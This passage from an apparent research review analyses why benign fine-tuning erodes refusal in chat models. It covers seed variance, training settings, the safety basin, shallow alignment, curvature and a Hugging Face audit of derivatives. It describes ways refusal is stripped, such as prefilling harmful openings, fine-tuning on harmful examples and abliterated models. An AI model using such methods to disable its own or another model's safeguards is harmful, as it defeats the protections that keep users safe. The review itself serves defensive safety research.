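| Kim and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Full, 0.00005 | Missing refusal phrases | Stays high |

Qi's Llama model gave 53, 55 and 43 harmful answers out of 330, but a different seed could easily produce that drop. GPT-3.5 Turbo's count fell further and more steadily, from 105 to 76, but Qi's team couldn't control the other settings.

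Vishnubhotla's Llama-8B became less harmful over the epochs of fine-tuning on GSM8K, while Lyu's model became more harmful on the same data, so the dataset doesn't explain the disagreement.

The choice of judge probably explains part of the disagreement. A harm judge and a compliance judge can give opposite trends for the same models, as they did for Vishnubhotla's Llama-1B. Qi and colleagues suspected that overtrained models also get worse at answering harmful questions. Such a model would still comply, which Fraser's judge would count, but a harm judge would find less to flag in its answers. Kim's result doesn't fit this explanation, because a keyword judge ignores the quality of an answer. A fall in the rate it measures means that the model used refusal phrases more often.

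Another likely cause is the amount of training. Fraser's models trained for five epochs, or about 1,140 updates, and the learning rate summed over those updates is about 0.02. In Vishnubhotla's runs on Alpaca, the sum is about 0.13 in the first epoch alone. Both teams used LoRA, so Fraser's models may have stopped training while harmfulness was still rising, before the stage at which Vishnubhotla's recovered. If so, training Fraser's models for longer should eventually lower their rates. A better test would score the same checkpoints with both judges, over several seeds. Fraser's team used five seeds but relied mainly on a compliance judge, while Vishnubhotla's team used both judges but did not repeat runs with different seeds.

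The last epoch matters most to customers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that it generally gave the best task accuracy, so customers are most likely to deploy that version.

### How much of the loss comes from poor settings

Kim and colleagues argue that poor optimization choices often cause the safety loss, and that it isn't inevitable. They searched over batch sizes, learning rates, accumulation steps and epochs, and compared the best combination with ordinary fine-tuning. The table gives harmfulness rates on AdvBench.

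| Model and training data | Ordinary settings | Best settings found |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 18.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Dolly | 63.5% | 13.3% |
| Phi-3-3B, Dolly | 49.0% | 18.3% |

The Llama figures come from a search for refusal phrases. Kim and colleagues describe a language-model judge for the comparison that includes Qwen and Phi, but the Llama figures in that comparison are identical to those from the phrase search, so it is unclear which method produced the last two rows. The quality of Llama's answers, which GPT-4o scored from 1 to 10, rose from 4.46 to 4.89 with Dolly and fell from 4.98 to 4.67 with Alpaca.

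Other measurements support a link between safety loss and the size of the weight update. Kim and colleagues found that harmfulness tended to rise with the distance between the fine-tuned and released weights. Averaging the two sets of weights equally brought the harmfulness rate below 3%. Adding random noise to the released weights destroyed refusal well before it did much damage to ordinary answers.

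Kim's numbers support a weaker conclusion than the one the paper draws. Its ordinary settings were unusually damaging. Qi's Llama, trained on Alpaca with the official settings, scored 5.2% on the same prompts with a keyword judge, lower than Kim's tuned 8.1%. The table gives one figure per combination of settings and no spread across seeds, so the best of many combinations also benefits from luck. On jailbreak prompts, Kim's tuned Llama still gave harmful answers 48.9% of the time, down from 57.5%.

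The data matters too. Careful settings can prevent much of the damage from Dolly, but Orca, another general instruction dataset, did almost none to begin with. When Kim and colleagues trained Llama on 15,000 examples from Orca, the rate on AdvBench was 0%, and with 50,000 examples it was 0.2%.

Their own remedy is to keep a running average of the weights during training:

$$\bar\theta_t = m\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-m)\,\theta_t$$

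With $m = 0.25$, Llama's rate after Dolly fell to 2.7% without any extra safety data. The paper attributes this to the average holding the model near its released weights. But in the formula, the released weights have a share of only $0.25^t$, which is below one in a million after ten updates, so the average is almost the same as the latest weights. If training instead continues from the average at each step, every step is a quarter shorter. Neither version explains such a large drop, so the cause remains unclear.

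### Methods that leave the weights alone

Some fine-tuning methods don't change the model's weights. Prompt tuning places a few trained vectors in front of the user's prompt, and P-tuning is similar but uses a more flexible template. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) compared both methods with two adapter methods, LoRA and IA³. IA³ trains vectors that rescale some of the model's internal signals. They fine-tuned 235 versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B on harmless conversations and tested each on eleven categories of harm.

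The prompt-based methods reduced safety more often than the adapters did. Qi and colleagues had found a similar effect with prefix tuning, a related method, which raised the harmfulness rate of Llama-2-7b-Chat to 24.8% after training on Alpaca. The size of the weight update is therefore a poor guide to safety loss when comparing methods, because trained vectors can steer a model away from refusing without changing any weights.

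The change in safety also depended heavily on which released model was fine-tuned. Llama was comparatively stable, Qwen improved slightly, Gemma lost the most safety, and Mistral varied the most. Safety also tended to fall in 96 further models trained on coding data, and the results did not differ significantly from those of the matched conversational runs.

Most people who customize open models with parameter-efficient methods are choosing between LoRA settings, though, rather than between adapters and prompt-based methods. Taraghi and colleagues collected the configuration files of 49,982 parameter-efficient models on Hugging Face, and 48,007 of the models (96%) used LoRA.

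### The prompt template

A template is the fixed text around the user's message, including any system prompt. It matters because fine-tuning makes the answers in the customer's training data more likely given that text. Qi and colleagues used the same system prompt in training and testing, so they tested the model under the conditions in which training had changed its behavior.

In 2024, Lyu and colleagues used this to propose a remedy called "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing", which fine-tunes a model without a safety prompt and adds one when the model goes into use. The mismatch is deliberate. The model learns the customer's answers on inputs without the safety prompt, so more of its original refusal behaviour survives on inputs that include it. They reported that this greatly reduced the rise in unsafe behaviour for Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5 Turbo models. The method requires no extra training,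 but it depends on whoever deploys the model including the safety prompt, and someone who downloads a fine-tuned model from a public site may run it without one.

### Whether protective settings narrow the spread

Gentler training settings usually lower the average harmfulness rate. A customer who trains only one model also needs to know whether these settings make a bad run less likely, which depends as much on the spread between runs as on the average.

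There is a simple reason to expect a narrower spread. Suppose that a new seed shifts the log-odds of a harmful answer, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by a random amount with standard deviation $\tau$. The harmfulness rate $p$ then has a standard deviation of about

$$\sigma_p \approx p\,(1-p)\,\tau$$

The spread between runs is widest at 50% and shrinks near 0% and 100%. With $\tau = 0.1$, close to what Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's three seeds imply for Llama-3-8B, a model at 2.4% would vary by about 0.2 points and a model at 44.8% by about 2.5. If this is right, LoRA's protection at 100 examples would vary very little between runs, and a larger LoRA run would lose both the protection and the low variation.

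The data from He and colleagues don't follow this pattern. Their runs on 100 random Alpaca examples had a much lower average rate than their runs on the 100 most damaging ones. The formula predicts about half as much spread for the runs on random examples as for the runs on damaging ones, but they had more. A low average can come from a mixture of runs that kept nearly all their refusal and runs that lost a good part of it.

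The experiments on training settings don't settle whether those settings change how much the safety loss varies from run to run. Fraser and colleagues used five seeds but only one learning rate and one batch size. Guo and colleagues used two seeds per setting but report only the averages. The closest measurement comes from the comparison of RepNoise and BECON, the two defences against harmful training data. When the learning rate changed, the spread across seeds widened for RepNoise and narrowed for BECON, so the direction of the effect depended on the starting model.

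*SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the spread between tasks. It trained a small safety adapter once for each model family and attached it to models fine-tuned, as customers might do, on four classification and reasoning tasks. The table averages results over the paper's three sets of harmful prompts, as judged by the moderation model Beaver-dam-7B. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest harmfulness across the four tasks.

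| Model | Average rate, fine-tuned | Average rate, with adapter | Gap, fine-tuned | Gap, with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 40.2% | 35.8% | 10.7 points | 9.1 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.9% | 32.6% | 18.3 points | 10.2 points |
| GLM-4-9B | 23.7% | 11.8% | 7.2 points | 6.8 points |

The adapter narrowed the gap between tasks a lot for Qwen. For GLM, it halved the average but barely changed the gap, so a customer's choice of task still mattered nearly as much as before the repair.

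A defence can also add variation. *AsFT* (2025) reports that SafeInstr and BEA, two defences that add safety examples to the customer's data, worked well only within a narrow range of learning rates, and that harmfulness rose quickly outside it. Two customers who use the same defence but different learning rates could get very different results. *AsFT*'s own method, which restricts the direction of the weight update, worked well over a wider range.

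*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proposes changing the training objective to limit how often safety gets worse. Most defences instead add an average safety penalty to the customer's objective. In the paper's experiments, the limit reduced the rate of safety regressions compared with the usual penalties. It would protect a customer from an unlucky run only if it held across seeds as well as prompts.

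## Theories of why harmless updates weaken refusal

Maths problems and product descriptions don't mention harmful requests, so it isn't obvious why training on them should affect refusal. Researchers have proposed several explanations since 2024. Each has implications for how much two runs of the same recipe can differ, but nearly all the tests so far compare datasets or models rather than random seeds.

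### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, changed the weights of chat models at random and measured what happened to refusal. They used four models with seven or eight billion weights each, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna families. For each one they drew a random direction $\hat d$ in the space of all its weights, scaled it to the size of the weights in each layer, and measured the harmfulness rate $S$ at different distances $\alpha$ along it:

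$$f(\alpha) = S(\theta + \alpha \hat d)$$

At $\alpha = 0.1$, the change is a tenth of the size of the weights. The test used 80 AdvBench prompts and a search for refusal phrases.

For small $\alpha$ the rate hardly changed, but beyond a certain distance it rose almost vertically in all four models. Peng and colleagues call the flat region around the released model the safety basin. General ability instead declined gradually with distance. The models still wrote fluent text outside the basin, so the sharp rise doesn't come from gibberish that happens to lack refusal phrases.

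An edge like this would turn small differences between runs into large ones. Suppose that a model gives 2% harmful answers inside the basin and 70% outside, that the edge lies at a distance of 1, and that a new seed changes the distance travelled by a standard deviation of 0.05. These invented numbers give the following results:

| Average distance travelled | Runs that cross the edge | Average harmfulness rate | Standard deviation across seeds |
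|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 2.5 points |
| 0.95 | 16% | 12.8% | 24.8 points |
| 1.00 | 50% | 36.0% | 34.0 points |
| 1.05 | 84% | 59.2% | 24.8 points |
| 1.15 | 99.9% | 69.9% | 2.5 points |

A customer whose fine-tuning recipe usually stops just short of making the model unsafe would get an unsafe model in about one run in six.

Measured results vary less between seeds than a clean step would produce. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks, the rate of harmful responses averaged 41%. A clean step would produce a very large spread at that average, but the standard deviation over three seeds was 2.5 points. The runs by He and colleagues on 100 random Alpaca examples come closer, averaging 13.0% with a standard deviation of 8.6 points, but that is still only a third of what the step would give. The most likely reason is that the model stops refusing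 different harmful prompts at different distances from its starting point. The rate then rises gradually, and a 5% difference in distance changes it by only a few points.

Fine-tuning also moves weights in non-random directions, and the direction matters more than the distance. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 to every weight of Qwen2.5-7B, and the model's average safety score on AdvBench stayed at 0.9 or above. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B on 100 Alpaca examples, training could move a weight by only about 0.00125, less than half the standard deviation of the noise. Yet the harmfulness rate on the benchmark from Qi's team rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. *AsFT* describes the basin as narrow for this reason, long in the direction that safety training moved the weights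 and short in directions associated with harmful behaviour.

The paper on basin-like landscapes also derives a guaranteed minimum for safety after fine-tuning. Guarantees of this type usually take the form

$$p_{\text{after}} \ \ge\ \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{before}}) - \frac{D}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $p$ is the average safety score under noise, $D$ the total distance between the two sets of weights, $\sigma$ the noise level and $\Phi$ the cumulative bell curve. With a score of 0.9 and $\sigma = 0.003$, the guaranteed score falls below one half once $D$ exceeds 0.0038. A single update that moves each of 7.6 billion weights by 0.00005 covers a distance of about 4.4, more than a thousand times as far. The guarantee is correct, but it has run out before the second batch.

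Peng and colleagues used the basin to define VISAGE, a risk score for released models. It averages the safety margin, 100 minus the harmfulness rate, over random changes of up to half the size of the weights. Llama 2 scored 85.3 and Vicuna 73.3. After training on ten harmful examples, Llama 2 answered 85.2% of AdvBench prompts and Vicuna 89.2%, so the model with the higher score was slightly safer. This is weak evidence for the score, because the gap is small, the test covers only two models, and the training data was harmful. A score computed from the released model alone is also the same for every customer and every seed, so it can't explain differences between two derivatives of one model.

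### The first few words of the answer

Xiangyu Qi, who led the 2023 experiments on benign fine-tuning, offered a different explanation with Panda and other colleagues in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). They argue that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins, which they call shallow alignment. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful prompts.

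The first few words of an answer largely determine whether the rest is harmful, even in a model without safety training. The pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the prompts, but starting its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered the rate to 2.1%. Conversely, starting the chat model's answers with the first five tokens of a harmful answer raised its rate from near zero to 42.1%.

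To see where the two models differ, Qi and colleagues compared their next-token probabilities at each position of a harmful answer, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they separate. Nearly all of the difference lay in the first few tokens. The probability of a whole harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is a product,

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

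so training can push it to zero by suppressing the first token $h_1$ and leaving the rest alone. Ordinary safety data gives training no reason to go further, since people don't write examples in which an assistant starts to help with a bomb and then refuses. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) makes this into a theorem. A pretrained model that has begun a harmful answer tends to carry on with it, the gradient of safety training is then tiny at late positions, and each further update leaves them as they were.

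Benign fine-tuning also disturbs the first tokens of a response. A chat model tends to open a friendly answer with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while a customer's examples usually start directly with a summary or a database query. This mismatch produces very large gradients on the first tokens. Qi and colleagues suggest that the resulting updates overshoot and disrupt refusal openings as well. They found that most of the safety loss in Llama-2-7B-Chat came in the first ten updates. On Samsum, a set of dialogues to summarize, its harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in ten updates and reached only 25.5% after more than 600. On SQL Create Context, a set of database queries, the rate was 13.6% after ten updates and 14.9% at the end.

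They then tried to protect the first tokens directly. Their modified objective multiplies the gradient at each token position $t$ by a weight,

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-\beta_t \Delta_t}}, \qquad \Delta_t = \log \pi_{\text{released}}(y_t) - \log \pi_{\theta}(y_t)$$

The weight $w_t$ starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the fine-tuned model makes the customer's token $y_t$ more likely than the released model did. A large $\beta_t$ on the first five tokens makes the weight shrink sooner for those tokens. Because $w_t$ is 1 at the first update, it has no effect then, so the researchers also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates (a warm-up). The table shows the effect of each change separately.

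| Training data | Ordinary | Ordinary, with warm-up | Protected tokens, no warm-up | Protected tokens, with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsum | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |

On Samsum, the warm-up alone removed almost all of the damage without reducing performance on the customer's task, while the protected objective alone removed none. Qi and colleagues' conclusion that most of the improvement comes from the protected objective therefore holds for the harmful examples but not for Samsum. For benign data, the table supports the idea that a few oversized early updates do the harm more strongly than the idea that the first five tokens play a special role.

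If this is right, the batches that the seed places first have an outsized influence on the finished model, and a warm-up should shrink the differences between runs. With the protected objective and a warm-up, the standard deviation over three rounds on Samsum fell from 2.5 points to 0.8. But a lower average also tends to narrow the spread, and some of the spread comes from randomly sampled answers, since even the released model varied by 0.2 points.

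The account doesn't easily explain the results for Gemma-7B. Gemma's refusals were as formulaic as Llama's and its alignment as shallow, but ordinary fine-tuning on the three benign datasets raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to at most 2.9%. Qi and colleagues trained Gemma at a quarter of Llama's learning rate, which may fully explain the difference.

Shallowness results from how developers train models, and they can change it. Qi and colleagues further trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which the answer starts out harmful and then switches to a refusal. Fine-tuning on Samsum then raised its rate of harmful answers to only 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original model. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples still raised it to 55.2%. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety before they answer, and finds that on safety prompts they differ from the starting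 model throughout the response. *ShallowDefend* still describes current models as shallow. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) protects refusal during fine-tuning by holding the model's confidence steady on a small set of safety-related tokens.

### Curvature and the fourth power of time

In a model with $n$ weights, a random change to the weights puts, on average, a fraction $d/n$ of its squared length into any fixed set of $d$ directions. If refusal depends on 1,000 directions in a model with 7 billion weights, the fraction is about one in 7 million. This would explain the flat floor of the safety basin, but it makes the harm from benign fine-tuning harder to understand, since an update for an unrelated task ought to miss the sensitive directions too. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that the first update does miss them, but that the path of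 training then bends towards them.

Their argument uses the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly a model's answers respond to small changes in its weights. Take a model with a single weight $w$ that refuses with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$ and otherwise complies. Its Fisher value is the average squared slope of the log-probability of its answer, which works out to $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.5$ the value is 0.25, and at $p = 0.99$ it is about 0.01, so the same nudge to $w$ matters 25 times more for the undecided model. With $n$ weights, the Fisher value becomes an $n \times n$ matrix $F$, and a small change $\Delta\theta$ costs

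$$\text{loss} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta$$

The loss here is the average drop in the log-probability of the answers the released model was trained to give, such as refusals. The eigenvectors of $F$ are independent directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ measures how steeply the loss rises along one of them.

Let $P$ pick out the part of a change that lies in the $d$ steepest directions. Let $g$ be the gradient of the customer's training loss at the released weights, and $\nabla g$ the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the gradient turns as the weights move. Springer and colleagues' alignment instability condition has three parts:

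- A few directions hold nearly all the sensitivity. The $d$ largest eigenvalues are each at least $\lambda$, and the rest sum to no more than a small number $\varepsilon$.
- The first update almost misses those directions: $\lVert P g \rVert \le \varepsilon$.
- The gradient turns towards them as training proceeds: $\lVert F^{1/2} P\, \nabla g\, g \rVert \ge \gamma$, where $\gamma$ is greater than zero.

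The fourth power follows in two steps. If training moves smoothly downhill for a time $t$, which is the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates, the weights change by

$$\theta(t) - \theta^* \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,\nabla g\, g$$

The first term has almost no component in the sensitive directions, because of the second part of the condition. The second term does, and its size there, weighted by steepness, is at least $\gamma t^2/2$. A driver who holds the wheel slightly off centre drifts out of the lane in the same way, slowly at first and then faster. Putting that drift into the formula for the loss squares it:

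$$\text{loss} \ \gtrsim\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\gamma^2 t^4}{8}$$

Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the loss by $2^4 = 16$. Suppose that the loss equals this minimum and is 0.01 after 10 updates:

| Updates | Loss | Typical probability of the same refusal, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 20 | 0.16 | 85% |
| 40 | 2.56 | 8% |

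Refusal would seem intact in a test after 10 updates and collapsed in a test after 40, even though the growth is smooth throughout. The last row is only an extrapolation, because the formula assumes small changes and a 92% drop is large.

The proof is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The lower bound on the loss subtracts an error that grows with $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ for small $t$ (0.001 against 0.0001 at $t = 0.1$). The quartic law therefore holds only if that error is small. It also applies only after the curved drift has overtaken any small drift caused by the first update, so at best it describes a window early in training.

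Existing measurements mostly fall outside that window. In the 2023 experiments with Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a learning rate 2.5 times as high roughly doubled the harmfulness rate, whereas under the law the loss would have been 39 times as large. But those runs lasted at least 390 updates, and a harmfulness rate can't exceed 100%. Guo and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B extra safety training by preference optimization and then fine-tuned it on Alpaca. Its harmfulness rate rose from 0% to 67.0% with 100 examples and to 67.9% with 5,000, so the loss had levelled off long before 5,000 examples.

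Springer and colleagues tested parts of the condition. They estimated the Fisher matrix for refusal from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions dominate. Some of this concentration is automatic, because a matrix built from 100 gradients can't have more than 100 nonzero eigenvalues, but the steep decline among those 100 is evidence that a few directions do dominate. They did not compute the coupling $\gamma$, which the whole argument depends on, because it would have taken too much computation.

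They instead used an overlap score, $\Delta\theta^\top F \Delta\theta$, where $\Delta\theta$ is the fine-tuned model's actual weight change. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and had Gemini 2.5 Flash score the models' answers to AdvBench from 1 to 5. Under full fine-tuning, the overlap score was generally higher for harmful and subtly harmful data than for benign data. It did not identify the 100 Alpaca examples that He and colleagues had selected as most damaging, and it didn't track harm under LoRA, which most customers use.

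It also seems better at sorting datasets by type than by how much damage they did. Full fine-tuning on 100 random maths problems, which counted as benign, raised Qwen's harmfulness score from 1.24 to 3.42, close to the 3.86 it reached after training on deliberately bad medical advice. Llama's score went from 1.11 to 1.10 after LoRA training on the maths problems, although Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

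The theory models training as a smooth descent on the average loss over the whole dataset, with no shuffling and no random starting values, so two runs that differ only in seed would follow the same path. With real batches, they don't. A 10% difference in the effective coupling would make the safety loss differ by 21%, but the theory can't predict which run gets the larger coupling.

### A broken route from recognition to refusal

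Guo and colleagues also use the Fisher matrix, and they locate the damage in the network's last layers. In their view, a fine-tuned model still recognizes a harmful request, but those layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal.

The researchers estimated a separate Fisher matrix for each block of weights, using 100 harmful prompts paired with refusals, and took the largest eigenvalue as the block's sharpness. Extra safety training had lowered the sharpness of Llama-3.1-8B about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the middle layers became flatter still, while sharpness in the last layer rose 11.2-fold. In a comparison model trained to answer science questions, the same 100 examples raised the last layer's sharpness for that task only 1.2-fold. These figures are averages over five seeds used to estimate the Fisher matrix, not over five separate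 fine-tuning runs.

Springer and colleagues assume that the released model is in a sharply curved region, but Guo and colleagues' measurement suggests that safety training leaves it in an unusually flat one. The disagreement comes partly from how Guo and colleagues estimate sharpness. They use only the slope for the refusal answer, which in the one-weight model gives a sharpness of $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability of refusing. That is 0.0001 when the model refuses with 99% probability and 0.01 when it refuses with 90%. A model that becomes less likely to refuse for any reason will look sharper by this measure. The 11.2-fold rise could therefore be a result of lost refusal as easily as its cause. It can't be only a result, because sharpness fell in the middle layers, so the location of the change is better evidence than its size.

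Guo and colleagues tested for a cause with activation patching. They ran the same harmful prompt through the model before and after fine-tuning, and copied one layer's internal state from the original model into the fine-tuned one at the point where the answer begins. They then measured the refusal margin, the score of the most likely refusal word minus the score of the most likely compliant word. Copying the state after the last layer restored 96.9% of the original margin. The reverse copy, from the fine-tuned model into the original, made the original's margin negative, so compliance became more likely than refusal.

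The 96.9% figure does little to show what kind of damage fine-tuning caused, because almost any kind would yield a figure close to 100%. Only a rescaling step and a conversion into word scores follow the last layer, so copying that layer's state from the original model transfers nearly the whole result of its computation, including everything the earlier layers did. The finding that copying earlier layers had less effect is more useful, because it means that the fine-tuned model's later layers still pushed towards compliance when they started from the original model's state. A separate layer-by-layer reading of the scores fits this. The refusal signal still grew through the network after fine-tuning, but the compliance signal started earlier and grew larger.

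Refusal was also easy to restore. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, ten safety examples returned the harmfulness rate to 0%, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. General ability mostly held up, though accuracy on BoolQ fell by 10.6 points in one case. Guo and colleagues take the easy recovery as a sign that the model's knowledge of harm had survived. They draw the same conclusion from a fixed refusal opening, which cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in a model trained on about 10,000 extra safety examples. But when Qi and colleagues gave such an opening to the pretrained Llama-2-7B in 2024, the model improved just as much, even though it had no refusal training to preserve. The opening works because pretraining teaches a model how a text that starts with an apology usually continues. The ten-example result is stronger evidence, and it would be more convincing alongside a test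 of how many examples a model needs if it has never learned to refuse.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) places the change earlier in the computation. It describes the internal states produced by harmful prompts drifting away from the region that triggers refusal, or that region rotating. Both explanations could apply to one model, but they suggest different repairs, since protecting only the last layers would not prevent drift that begins in the middle layers.

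### Whether the data has to conflict with safety

The accounts disagree most about what makes a customer's harmless examples damaging. In one view, the damage comes from examples whose gradients oppose safety training. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes the work by He and colleagues this way, as showing that the loss is concentrated in an identifiable part of the data. Guo and colleagues hold that this conflict isn't necessary, since their low-conflict examples also did heavy damage, and Springer and colleagues agree. Conflict is also unnecessary in the 2024 account of shallow alignment, in which an ordinary summary does harm merely by starting without a pleasantry.

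Guo's comparison is good evidence against the strong form of the conflict view, but the researchers ranked the examples before training began. An example whose gradient looks neutral at the released weights may oppose refusal ten updates later, which is what Springer's third condition describes. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) makes a related objection to studies that examine a model only before and after fine-tuning. It tracked the weights during benign training and found a steady, cumulative drift in dangerous directions. Refusal can therefore weaken without conflict at the start, though conflict at some point during training may be hard to avoid. Measuring the gradients of Guo's low-conflict examples at every update would show whether they come to oppose refusal.

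If a minority of examples causes the weakening of refusal, a provider that screens customers' uploads will prevent most of it. If almost any data can weaken refusal, the provider has to change the training procedure, for instance with a warm-up, or test every fine-tuned model.

### Forecasting a single run

What a theory can forecast depends on what its measurement takes as input. A score computed before the run starts can't differ between seeds.

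| Measurement | What it needs | Can it differ between seeds? | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISAGE, from the safety basin | The released model | No | Ranked two models correctly, after harmful training |
| Risk scores for each example | The released model and the customer's data | No | Rank examples by the damage they do |
| Harmfulness after ten updates, from shallow alignment | The start of the run | Yes | Close to the final rate on two datasets, with one model |
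| Overlap score, from the curvature theory | The finished weights | Yes | Separates most dataset types under full fine-tuning, fails under LoRA |
| Last-layer sharpness, from the routing account | The finished weights | Yes | One fine-tuning recipe compared with a control task |

The safety basin and the quartic law explain why a group of fine-tuned models loses safety on average, and VISAGE might help a developer choose which model to release. The risk score in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* can distinguish between two customers with different data, and its ranking carried over between model families and from LoRA to full fine-tuning. However, it would give the same forecast for all five of a customer's seeds.

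A customer could use only the last three measurements to detect that a particular run went badly. Two of them need the finished model, and by then it is simpler to test the model directly on a few hundred harmful prompts. Springer and colleagues present the overlap score as a way to assess risk in advance, but it needs the trained weights, so it can come before the harmfulness test but not before fine-tuning. The third measurement, a check after ten updates, takes little compute and could let the customer stop a bad run early. The evidence for it comes from two datasets and Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was damaged unusually early. In models that lose refusal gradually, as Llama-3.1-8B did under LoRA, the check would probably find nothing.

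Fraser and colleagues come closest to having the data for a proper test, since they used five seeds and saved the model after every epoch. They plot the highest and lowest rates at each epoch but not the individual runs, so the plots don't show whether the seed that looked worst after one epoch was still the worst after five.

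## Derivatives in use: public audits, hosted services and rules

Researchers trained all the models described so far in order to study them, so they knew the starting model and what they had changed. Many people who fine-tune models for their own purposes upload them with only a few lines of description, so whoever downloads them has to guess the other details.

### Eleven derivatives out of 2,688

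In 2026 Han and Takahashi published an audit of such models, along with the safety patch described earlier. They used a January 7, 2026 snapshot of Hugging Face to rank text models with one to two billion weights by number of derivatives. Llama-3.2-1B had the most, with 845 fine-tuned versions and 617 adapters, which are small files of added weights such as those LoRA produces.

They collected 2,688 derivatives of the four leading models and searched the descriptions, called model cards, for words about fine-tuning and safety. That left 1,298. A language model then read each card and answered four yes-or-no questions about what its maker had documented:

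| Does the card document... | Cards with a yes |
|---|---|
| the task? | 1,067 |
| the training method? | 1,060 |
| the training data? | 362 |
| anything about safety? | 147 |

Only 65 cards covered all four. Han and Takahashi picked models by hand from the best-documented cards, aiming for a mix of tasks and methods, and kept only the Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B families. The final 14 checkpoints are the two official chat models, Meta's pretrained Llama-3.2-1B, and 11 derivatives.

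They scored each checkpoint from 0 to 100 on four axes, where higher is always better:

- Safety is 100 minus the average harmfulness rate over five sets of harmful prompts, including HarmBench and AdvBench.
- Cyber is the same calculation for five sets of requests for help with hacking.
- Excess is the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model answers.
- General is accuracy on two tests of knowledge and reasoning.

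Three language models voted on each answer. The table gives each tested model's change from the official chat model of its family, in points. A safety change of −14.2 means the average harmfulness rate rose by 14.2 points.

| Model | What its maker trained it for | Safety | Cyber | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-1B family** | | | | |
| Pretrained Llama | (no chat training) | −17.5 | −34.5 | +3.5 |
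| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation, with content-safety data | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Calling software functions | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 |
| code-instruct | Writing code | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 |
| CyberXP Agent | Assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 |
| Abliterated | Removing refusals | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 |
| APIGen-FC | Calling software functions | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Step-by-step instructions | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 |
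| **Qwen3-1.7B family** | | | | |
| Sushi-Coder | Competitive programming | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 |
| hh_harmful | Instructions, with harmful data | −2.7 | +2.9 | −18.6 |
| DynaGuard | Checking other models' output | +0.5 | −4.3 | −23.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Calling software functions | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 |

Qwen3-1.7B-FC had the largest gain in the table, but it refused more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones, which makes it less useful. It answered about 17% of the harmless but alarming requests, compared with 46.4% for the official Qwen model.

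### What the spread contains

Three of these models don't belong in an estimate of what ordinary customers do to safety. The pretrained Llama is not a derivative of the chat model, although Han and Takahashi include it in their average loss of 4.9 points for the family. The other two, Abliterated and hh_harmful, were designed to weaken refusal or trained on harmful examples.

| Group | Models | Lowest and highest safety change | Average | Standard deviation |
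|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all | 8 | −17.5, +6.2 | −4.9 | 7.6 |
| Llama, without the pretrained and deliberately unsafe models | 6 | −14.2, +6.2 | −3.3 | 6.6 |
| Qwen, all | 4 | −13.5, +18.5 | +0.7 | 13.3 |
| Qwen, without the deliberately unsafe model | 3 | −13.5, +18.5 | +1.8 | 16.0 |

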